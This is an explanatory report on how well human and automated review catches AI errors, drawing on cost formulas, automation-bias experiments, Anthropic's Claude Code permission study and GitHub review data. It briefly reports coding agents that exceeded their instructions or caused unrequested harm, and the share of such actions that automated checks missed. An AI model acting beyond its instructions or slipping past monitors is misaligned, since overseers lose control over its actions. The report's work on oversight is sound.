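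A reviewer can still be useful when the AI is more accurate overall. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) prove in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* that, when the reviewer's decision replaces the software's, accuracy improves only if the reviewer is more accurate than the software on the cases sent for review. A doctor who does worse than the tool overall may still do better on blurred scans, which the tool reads poorly.

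Yu and colleagues tested their formulas on software that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. They assumed a missed warm day costs 100 times as much as a review, and a false alarm three times as much. With a perfect reviewer, checking a prediction of safe water is then worthwhile if its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, but checking a warning is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds a third. The cheapest policy they tried sent the predictions for 31% of days to a reviewer and cost 0.416 units a day, where one unit is the price of a review. A fully automatic rule cost 0.596 units a day, and reviewing every prediction would have cost at least 1. The river data were real, but the costs and the reviewer were hypothetical.

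Selective review can also apply to parts of an output. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes letting software accept low-risk fields in a financial document while people check the critical or uncertain ones. Lonkar has not tested the proposal.

The risk of leaving one of an agent's actions unchecked may depend on its other actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula that accounts for this. If errors don't spread and every action carries the same risk, the cheapest choice is to review every action when the expected harm of an action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and otherwise to review none. If errors spread from one unchecked action to the next, reviewing only some of the actions can be best. In the book's example, a person should review about a fifth of the actions even though the harm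 per action is a third of the review cost.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) takes some of these quantities from an experiment in which consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes over a task and were right 84.5% of the time. Consultants with GPT-4 and some advice on prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. AI saved 11.5 minutes per task but added 24.5 errors per 100 tasks, so it saved time overall only if someone could correct an error in less than about 47 minutes (11.5/0.245). The method is more useful than this figure, because the experimenters deliberately chose a task that GPT-4 handled badly and the model is now old.

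All these formulas treat the catch rate as fixed, but Bauer argues that people become less able to oversee a system when it performs well. If so, a falling error rate would reduce the value of review both because there would be fewer errors to catch and because reviewers would catch a smaller share of them.

### Several reviews of the same system

Supporters of review at every stage can reply that no single reviewer has to be very good. If five reviewers each catch 30% of faults, and their misses are independent of one another, about 17% of faults (0.7⁵) get past all five reviewers, who together catch the other 83%.

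But reviewers with the same training, documents and assumptions tend to miss the same things. Suppose that no reviewer can see 40% of faults, and that each reviewer independently catches half of the rest. Each still catches 30% overall, but five together catch only 58%, and adding more can never raise the figure above 60%. If all five notice the same faults, they catch no more than one reviewer would.

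| Number of reviews | Independent reviewers | 40% of faults invisible to all | Identical reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 58% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 60% | 30% |

The fifth review catches another 7% of all faults if the reviewers are independent and less than 2% if they share the blind spot, but it costs the same either way. A company would probably gain more from one reviewer with different expertise, such as a nurse who knows how hospitals will use the CT tool, than from another engineer reading the same test report.

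Each extra review is also another chance to reject good work. If each of five reviewers wrongly rejects 2% of sound projects, about 10% of sound projects will be rejected at least once. Five stages with two-day queues also delay a project by ten days, not counting any rework.

The calculation unrealistically treats all faults as equally easy to find at every stage. Dropping the training data review because of its low overall catch rate would be a mistake if nobody at a later stage could find the faults it catches.

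### Checking a sample

A sampling audit costs much less than approving every output, and it works well for common errors. Suppose a system produces 60 faulty outputs among many thousands, and an auditor checks a random 5% of all outputs. Each faulty output has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 60 are left out is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, and the auditor has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the auditor recognises only 80% of the faulty outputs in the sample, the chance of finding at least one falls to 91%.

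On average the sample contains three of the 60 faults, and the other 57 take effect unless someone investigates and finds them. The audit is therefore mainly useful as a warning. A hospital that discovers several misread scans from a new scanner can suspend the tool before it misreads hundreds more.

If an auditor checks a random 5% of outputs, a single disastrous output has only a 5% chance of being in the sample. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the auditor would have to check 95% of outputs, which saves almost no work. Random sampling therefore suits systems whose errors are frequent and individually minor. Where one error could kill someone, an organisation needs either a way to pick out the dangerous cases or a person to review every output.

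### Catalini, Hui and Wu's model

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models what happens across a whole economy if AI keeps getting cheaper and human checking does not. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The paper argues that human time for checking, which it calls verification, will replace intelligence as the main limit on growth.

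They arrange tasks by how hard they are to automate and give each task two costs:

cost to automate = difficulty ÷ scale of AI

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback time ÷ expert's experience

The scale of AI, meaning its computing power combined with accumulated knowledge, can grow without limit. Feedback time is how long it takes to learn whether work was right, and it ranges from milliseconds for a programming error to years for an investment. Experience allows an expert to judge sooner. A firm automates a task if automation costs less than a worker's wage, and can afford to verify the work if verification costs less than the "verification budget", the most anyone will pay for safety on that task.

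The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks:

| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do it cheaply | 30 (the "safe industrial zone") | 30 (the "runaway risk zone") |
| AI cannot do it cheaply | 20 (the "human artisan zone") | 20 (the "pure tacit zone") |

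Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, AI can do 60 cheaply and people can afford to verify 50, but only 30 tasks are in both groups. The gap is 10 percentage points, which understates the danger because 30 of the tasks AI can do cheaply would go unverified. The paper acknowledges that the gap is a net figure and that the risk depends on the number of unverified tasks. A strict review mandate would force firms either to stop automating those 30 tasks or to spend more on verifying them than they think it is worth.

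In the model, growing computing power steadily moves tasks into the top row. Automation also takes away the routine work through which junior staff gain experience, which the authors call the "missing junior loop". In their simplest version, long-run experience equals the time people spend on routine work and simulated practice, divided by the rate at which skills fade. If that time halves, experience eventually halves and verification costs twice as much. Experts who check AI also produce corrections that developers can use to train the experts' replacements. The authors call this the "codifier's curse".

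Catalini and colleagues conclude that keeping humans in the loop is unstable without deliberate investment. Firms gain from using unverified AI while other people bear much of the harm, so output could rise as its real value falls, which they call a "hollow economy". They expect firms to employ expert reviewers mainly where liability is high, as in health care and finance. As AI use grows, they think it is inevitable that reviewers will check only a sample of its output. They also warn against using AI to check AI.

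Their remedies would make human checking cheaper or more attractive to pay for. Strict liability would raise verification budgets, simulated practice would replace some of the lost experience, and better monitoring tools would shorten feedback time. In *Seeing real value from AI*, Murray reports that Catalini doubts governments could restrict AI to assisting people, because of the competitive pressure to deploy it.

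The model is a clear explanation of how unverified work could spread even among firms that act rationally, but it doesn't show whether this will happen or how fast. It takes wages, verification budgets and the growth of AI as given instead of estimating them from data, and the paper leaves the full mathematics of several extensions to a later version. The paper cites a study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That is consistent with a missing junior loop, but it doesn't show that those occupations will later run short of competent reviewers.

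Some of the conclusions follow from the authors' assumptions about costs. They assume that AI's cost falls towards zero, so it eventually does every task cheaply, while verification improves only if experience, wages or feedback time change. Better tools could shorten feedback time as quickly as computing power grows, and nothing in the model implies that one will outpace the other. The authors accept that some checking is already easy. For example, a person can rely on a correct mathematical proof without knowing how the AI found it.

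The treatment of waiting is also debatable. A verifier's cost is assumed to rise in proportion to feedback time, so checking an investment that takes five years to play out costs five times as much as checking one that takes a year. The stated justification is that the verifier remains responsible throughout. That is plausible for a guarantor, but a reviewer who spends two hours on a proposal and then moves on to other work costs an employer two hours' wages, however long the investment takes.

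The effect of reviewers' expertise on the cost of verification is uncertain. In the paper's basic model, more experienced reviewers make verification cheaper, but in an extension where their wages rise faster than their experience, it becomes more expensive. The result depends on how steeply experts' pay rises, which the paper does not measure.

### What researchers need to measure

To estimate the delay from review, researchers need to measure how much of a project's time review takes, how much of that time can overlap with other work, and how many items arrive for each available reviewer. They need to measure the workload at busy times as well as the average, because queues form at busy times. They also need to record later repairs, or they will overestimate the time saved by a hurried review.

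To calculate the benefit of review, analysts need to know how often the AI makes errors, how often reviewers catch them, and how often reviewers override correct outputs, all for the same kind of work. Experimenters can measure the last two by planting known errors among correct outputs, though people may be more alert in a short test than after a year of routine approvals. The harm an error causes is harder to establish, especially for rare disasters, and so is how often several reviewers miss the same errors.

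A company that knows what its reviewers cost still can't tell whether the money is well spent unless it also knows how many errors they catch. In the head-scan example, doubling the cost of a review from $20 to $40 would raise the error rate at which review breaks even from 0.37% to 0.62%. Cutting the catch rate from 80% to 20% would raise it to 1.5%.

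## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

Experimenters can measure the share of errors that reviewers catch because they plant the errors themselves. A hospital or bank can seldom work this out from its everyday records, because nobody knows for certain which outputs were wrong. The experiments usually involve short sessions, simplified tasks and participants who have little to lose from a mistake. In several of them, reviewers, some of whom were experts, missed more than half of the errors.

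### People and AI together, compared with either alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that compared how well people, an AI system, and the two together did the same task. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to output approval.

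The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality. To put the results on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues calculated an effect size called Hedges' *g*, which is roughly:

g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread around their average. If it is 10 points on a test, a *g* of −0.23 means people with AI scored 2.3 points lower than the comparison. Many experiments tried more than one arrangement, so the 106 experiments produced 370 effect sizes.

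People with AI did better than people alone (average effect +0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (average effect −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The first figure is relevant to a hospital that will employ a radiologist anyway, since it suggests that the tool helps, while the second matters more to a company that could let its software work unreviewed.

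The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with an effect of +0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, with an effect of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from a single study, in which the AI was equally accurate both times:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
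|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Out of every 100 bird photographs, the AI alone got 27 wrong, and people and the AI together got 10 wrong, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors, or 63%. With the hotel reviews, adding people lowered accuracy by four percentage points, so for every 100 reviews, people must have wrongly overridden the AI four more times than they corrected it.

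Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the software. If they are right, review will lose value as AI overtakes people at more tasks. But some errors do far more harm than others, so average accuracy is not the only consideration.

The average of −0.23 is a poor guide to any particular workplace, because the results varied widely and almost none of that variation was due to chance. The AI systems were also old, since the experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Most tested software that classified things or made predictions, rather than generative AI such as chatbots.

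Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they used AI agents to find and read the studies, and by 26 October 2026 had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53). Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

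On average, the newer experiments do not show the improvement Vaccaro had hoped for from generative AI. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, she argued that it suits collaboration better than earlier systems because people can draft, edit and redraft with it. The experiments do not show that the loss has grown either, because the two confidence intervals overlap. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it counts against having a person recheck everything the software has done.

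Only 30 papers were checked by hand at each step of the new analysis, so the agents may have made mistakes that nobody noticed. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so the newest models are probably missing.

### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how reviewers react to individual errors, which an average over many tasks cannot show. They had 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). Every mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed an AI system had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them.

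The suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, gives the results by experience:

| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was correct | Accuracy when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
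| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the share of wrong suggestions that the radiologists replaced with the right category, which is in effect a catch rate. This rate more than doubled with experience, but even the most experienced group missed over half of the errors. When the suggestions were correct, all three groups scored about the same, so a hospital that looked only at its radiologists' usual accuracy could not have told which of them could catch the tool's mistakes.

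The experiment does not show how much harm the wrong suggestions did compared with having no AI, because every reading came with a suggestion. Some of the gap between the columns therefore reflects the help that radiologists got from correct suggestions. The system was also wrong in 30% of the 40 later cases, which is probably more often than a hospital would tolerate.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) does include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) in 20 brain scans, once with the software and once without. On scans where the software had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan clear in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced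 readers stayed at 19. With so few readers, this is weak evidence that expertise fully protects reviewers from being misled by AI, especially as the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study did so badly.

Software can also mislead reviewers by marking nothing. In a newer mammography experiment, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the share of cancers the typical reader found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Eye-tracking showed that readers looked at these images less often and for less time. Some may therefore have missed the cancer because they hardly searched for it, not because they saw it and deferred to the software.

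### Approving an AI agent's commands

Radiologists expect to find something wrong in some of their images, but a programmer supervising an agent may approve hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one appears. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has traditionally asked its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people handle these requests.

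Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about permission requests. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without ever running the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which an AI model decides whether to allow each action.

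The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also counted the commands that only one of them stopped, and the rest of this table follows from those counts:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If a tester and the automated check had both needed to approve each command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. This is another example of shared blind spots, here between people and software, because the testers were more likely to miss the commands that the check also missed.

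Testers also became less careful as requests accumulated, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic does not explain how it decided when each dangerous command would appear. If the timing was not random, some of the fall could be due to differences between testers, since those who click through requests quickly reach their fiftieth sooner.

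There are several reasons to be cautious about the 13.6% figure. The testers worked in an artificial environment and would have lost nothing if a file were deleted, so programmers might be more careful with their own projects. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic designed the test and sells the product, and it benefits if customers let agents work longer without interruption. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and the commands were meant to be obvious. Even if real users caught dangerous commands four times as often, they would still miss almost half.

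Anthropic did not report how often the testers or the automated check rejected safe commands in this experiment. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives figures for the check alone. The check blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic warned in the article that the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and it still recommends that people review important changes to live systems.

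Records of real use fit the experiment but are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code. Most commands are safe, so a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. Plans are easier to disagree with, since a user can reject one that is harmless but not what they wanted. The difference between the 3% and 39% rejection rates therefore does not measure attention alone.

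Many users also avoid the approval requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some time switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about a whole class of commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A rule requiring approval of every command would have to prevent this, and users would have a strong incentive to get round it.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

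An agent's finished code is harder to judge than a single command. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with some knowledge of Python programming each used a coding agent on six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests did not detect. The researchers had warned everyone that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%.

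In 79% of the cases where reviewers missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. An organisation therefore can't rely on reviewers to report when a task is beyond their ability. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six or seven people in each of these groups.

### Discrimination and forecasts

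Laws on human oversight also rely on reviewers to stop software from discriminating. To test whether they do, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024).

The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers against the clock and to play a game in which they could return or keep borrowed money. They then trained software to predict who would do well. One version used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. A "fair" version ignored both. Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. About a third worked alone, a third with the discriminatory software and a third with the fair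 version. The researchers told those with software whether relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair and discriminatory versions equally, so the warning made no difference. Without software, they had favoured women and Germans. The fair version removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. With the discriminatory version, they chose against women and Italians, adopting the software's bias against women instead of correcting it.

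Blanket approval does not explain this, because even when the software clearly preferred one applicant, reviewers chose that person only about 55% of the time. When they overrode it, they were partly following their own preferences instead of correcting its bias. A high override rate is therefore no better evidence of good review than a low one.

The experiment gave the professionals little reason to be fair. They earned more if the applicant they chose did well, and the discriminatory software was the more accurate of the two (about 92% against 85%). But real employers face a similar conflict, and in follow-up interviews participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software. The researchers' decision to leave gender out of the model reduced gender bias more than the reviewers did,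 which supports checking the design before release.

In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, predicted how well American teenagers had done in a maths test. They received a short profile of each teenager and an estimate from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers had selected estimates that were almost identical from both sources. Of the participants, 108 had to submit the estimate unchanged, while 184 could adjust it.

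The people who could adjust the estimates did slightly worse, with predictions that were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for the unchanged estimates. They changed 63% of the estimates, so they were not approving them automatically. But they changed estimates with large errors less often than the others (60% compared with 64%), and by smaller amounts.

A likely reason is that participants had only the same nine facts about each teenager that the model had, so a misleading profile would have misled them too. They also never learned whether their predictions were right. A teacher who knew the teenager might have done much better. Outside evidence of the kind that California's new law on dismissals allows is more likely to help than a second look at the same data.

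Letting people make changes did raise the share who chose the model over another person's estimate by 7 percentage points, from 66%. Participants also strongly favoured keeping a human monitor for important decisions, even though the monitors reduced accuracy in this experiment. An organisation might therefore adopt human review to win people's trust, but it should not assume that review will also improve accuracy.

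### Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge anticipated many of these problems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). When a machine takes over routine work, its operator gets less practice and pays less attention. But the operator must still step in when the machine fails, which is when practice and attention matter most. The problem gets worse as the machine becomes more reliable, because the operator has to step in less often.

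In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so users begin to approve them based on a fluent summary. As users do less of the work themselves, they lose the skills needed to judge it. Developers may then make the problem worse by training new models on users' approvals. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, the training will reward confident-sounding output.

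Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns pages to read, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, often partway through a long plan. They also argue that better explanations would not be enough, since a tired user may not read them.

Experiments support the part of this argument about attention. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study is what Mitchell and colleagues would expect, and Dissanayake and colleagues found signs of an even faster decline. In some of their tasks, failed automatic tests alerted participants to a defect. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the very next task, but in only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but one task with correct code may have been enough to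 make people relax.

Loss of skill is harder to study because it would presumably take months or years, and these experiments lasted for one session or a few. Mitchell and colleagues' paper presents an argument rather than a measurement, and relies partly on users' own accounts of finding it hard to stay engaged. Dissanayake and colleagues found evidence that reviewers can get better with practice. After three tasks, they showed participants how their solutions had really performed, and the share of hidden defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%.

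### What might make reviewers better

That improvement suggests that reviewers need to find out when they were wrong. The study had no comparison group that went without the results, so some of the gain may have come from practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found a similar pattern. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice or feedback.

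Feedback mattered most when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.31). With both, they tended to do better (+0.30), though the estimate was uncertain enough that there may be no effect. This may be because an explanation makes a wrong answer more persuasive until people learn when to distrust it. None of the studies directly compared participants who got feedback with participants who didn't, so the difference could have other causes.

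If feedback does help, the 2024 meta-analysis may be too pessimistic for workplaces where people soon learn whether a decision was right. This could apply to programmers, who may find out within minutes that a command failed, but not to loan officers who reject applicants, because they will never learn whether those people would have repaid.

*Planted errors* can give reviewers feedback when they would not otherwise learn of their mistakes. An organisation inserts known errors among the real outputs, ensures that these errors can never take effect, and tells reviewers which ones they missed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this for noticing when a reviewer needs a break or retraining. The organisation could also measure what share of the planted errors its reviewers catch.

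Measuring each reviewer takes a fair number of planted errors. Someone who catches half of all errors has about a 5% chance of catching at least eight out of ten, which would make them look much better than they are. If a reviewer handles 200 outputs a day and 1% of them contain planted errors, reaching ten takes a working week. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognize the planted ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge staff.

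Another possibility is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. In Catalonia, officials use a system called RisCanvi to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. They see its assessment first, then press one button to confirm it or another to change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that they agree with it 96.8% of the time and suggests that this design encourages agreement because officials never have to state a judgement of their own. If radiologists had to record a finding before seeing the software's, they could not skip searching the image themselves, and any disagreement would be obvious.

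To make an independent decision, the reviewer has to do the whole task, so the AI saves no time on that case. This may be acceptable for a head scan, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent that issues hundreds of commands. An organisation could ask for independent decisions on a random sample of cases, which would keep reviewers in practice and take less of their time. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI.

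Human review of agents works better with fewer, larger decisions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent should finish a logical unit of work and then present all the changes together, so that the reviewer can see how they are related. Software can also approve routine steps and leave the rest to a person. Claude Code's auto mode does something like this, returning to manual approval if the automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. It is encouraging that users are more willing to reject plans, but no experiment has yet shown that they catch a larger share of the errors in a plan than in a series of commands. Batching also means that a reviewer may see a deletion only after it has happened, when it is too late to prevent it.

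*Breaks and rotation* address fatigue. If attention falls as requests accumulate, an organisation can limit how many each person handles before moving to other work, preferably including some tasks done without AI. This could have had only a limited effect in Anthropic's experiment, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start of a session.

The EU's AI Act and Colorado's new law both rely on training as a remedy. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from an AI model still misled doctors trained in AI literacy. One trial can't show that all such training fails, but it is a good reason to test trained reviewers with planted errors.

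## How AI-written code is reviewed in practice

Records from software projects can show how often people review an AI system's work when no researcher has asked them to, which experiments cannot. Most projects record each review in a *pull request*, a proposed change to shared code that others can inspect before it becomes part of the project. A programmer or an AI agent edits a copy of the code and submits the differences. Automatic tests run, reviewers comment on particular lines, and the author revises the change. A maintainer, who is responsible for the project, then merges the change or closes the request. Hosting platforms such as GitHub store each step, so researchers can count reviews across thousands of projects, including those that build AI.

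MIT Sloan divides software development into six stages, from writing lines of code to releasing the product. Pull requests are the fourth stage, and AI speeds up the stages before them much more than the stages after. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, attributes this to human bottlenecks. IT Brew reports that in the study, agents working alongside a developer raised lines of code written by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by only 20%.

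Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. That is low. In the formula economists commonly use with this measure, giving AI and people equal weight for illustration:

output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × people⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If human and AI effort both start at 1 and AI effort rises tenfold, output rises by only 26%, and further increases in AI effort add almost nothing. Human effort here includes design and planning as well as review, so the estimate does not isolate the delay from reviewers.

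### Who reviews agents' changes

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined pull requests in popular GitHub projects, using a public dataset called AIDev. In projects where the dataset also contained human-written changes, 71% of 9,616 agent-written pull requests had a recorded review. Of those reviewed, 58% had comments only from AI agents, 8% only from people and 34% from both. The table recalculates the results as shares of all pull requests:

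| Recorded reviewers | All agent-written changes (33,596) | Agent-written, in projects with both kinds (9,616) | Human-written, in the same projects (5,574) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| AI only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| People only | 4% | 6% | 17% |
| Both | 12% | 24% | 14% |

People took part in reviewing about 30% of the agent-written changes in the mixed projects and 31% of the human-written ones, so the low rate of human review there is not specific to AI-written code. The 71% figure also depends on which projects the comparison included. In those it left out, only about 26% of agent-written changes had any recorded review.

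Human review of agent-written code has quickly become more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, traced 2,860 GitHub projects up to February 2026. In May 2025, 34% of the projects with agent-written pull requests merged all of them without human review, but by February 2026 only 13% did. Across all merged agent-written changes, the share that no person had reviewed fell from over half to about 12%, close to the steady rate of about 14% for human-written changes. Some of the fall may have come from more cautious projects adopting agents later, rather than from early adopters changing their habits.

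Among projects that merged some changes unreviewed, people skipped review for 69% of the test changes made by agents but only 25% of the agents' bug fixes. Agarwal and colleagues think the projects chose what to review based on perceived risk. A rule requiring approval of every change would remove that choice.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined large AI projects from 224 organisations, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter, up to June 2026. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detectable AI use. The rate was typically eight percentage points lower for changes with detectable AI use, but this difference disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific users may account for it. For the 42 accounts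 that used automation to submit very large numbers of changes, the rate was below 30%.

Agent-written changes from outside contributors also receive less review than human-written ones. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) reports that, among 2,232 pull requests from people without permission to change a project directly, 63.6% of agent-written changes received an outside review, compared with 82.7% of human-written ones. The difference remained after adjustment for the size of the change and the project's popularity. However, an ignored pull request does no direct harm unless someone merges it.

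### What counts as a review

The person who reviews an agent's change is often the one who told the agent to make it. In the average project that Agarwal and colleagues studied, the person behind the pull request was the only human reviewer for 40% of agent-written changes and 22% of human-written ones. Someone else took part in reviewing about 25% of the agent-written changes and 48% of the human-written ones.

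The share of agent-written changes that receive independent review depends on whether the agent counts as the author. If it does, the person who gave it the task is an independent reviewer, and about two-thirds of agent-written changes receive independent review, compared with 48% of human-written ones. If the agent is only a tool, that person is checking their own work, and the share for agent-written changes falls to a quarter. A law requiring independent human review would have to specify whether the agent counts as the author.

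The records also omit people who read code without commenting. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) describes a manual inspection of 364 merged agent-written pull requests, 79% of which showed neither a visible exchange of feedback nor edits by a reviewer. Human involvement was visible in 29 of 49 pull requests by GitHub's Copilot, but in only 1 of 167 by OpenAI's Codex. Codex users may have corrected the code before opening the pull request, or they may have accepted it unread. The public record would look the same in both cases, so it may understate their work.

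Visible comments can also suggest more review than took place. In the mixed projects, Duma and colleagues classed 26% of people's comments on agent-written changes as instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. They also counted brief remarks such as "lgtm" (looks good to me) as human review, though these don't show whether the reviewer read the code carefully, or at all.

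Review comments have become sparser as the amount of code has grown. Bodkin and colleagues found that by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes with traces of AI and to 46% for other changes. Over about the same period, the median regular contributor's output of code rose to 2.83 times its earlier level. Multiplying these figures suggests that reviewers wrote between 1.0 and 1.3 times as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. This estimate is rough because the figures cover slightly different groups of changes. Cleaner code might also need fewer comments.

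### Merge rates, extra rounds and faults

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared changes that had received comments but no formal decision. Projects merged 68% of the 1,176 changes reviewed only by people and 45% of the 281 reviewed only by AI. The paper concludes that AI should not replace human reviewers, partly because many AI comments were of little use. In 60% of the 98 AI-reviewed changes that projects closed without merging, at most 30% of the comments raised an important problem, as judged mainly by keywords.

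The difference in merge rates only weakly supports that conclusion, because people may comment mainly on changes they already want and leave unwanted ones with only automatic comments. A high merge rate also does not show that review is good, since a reviewer who approved everything would have the highest rate.

When people do review AI-written code, it seems to take somewhat more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. This finding is compatible with many agent-written changes receiving no review, because unreviewed changes have no rounds to count.

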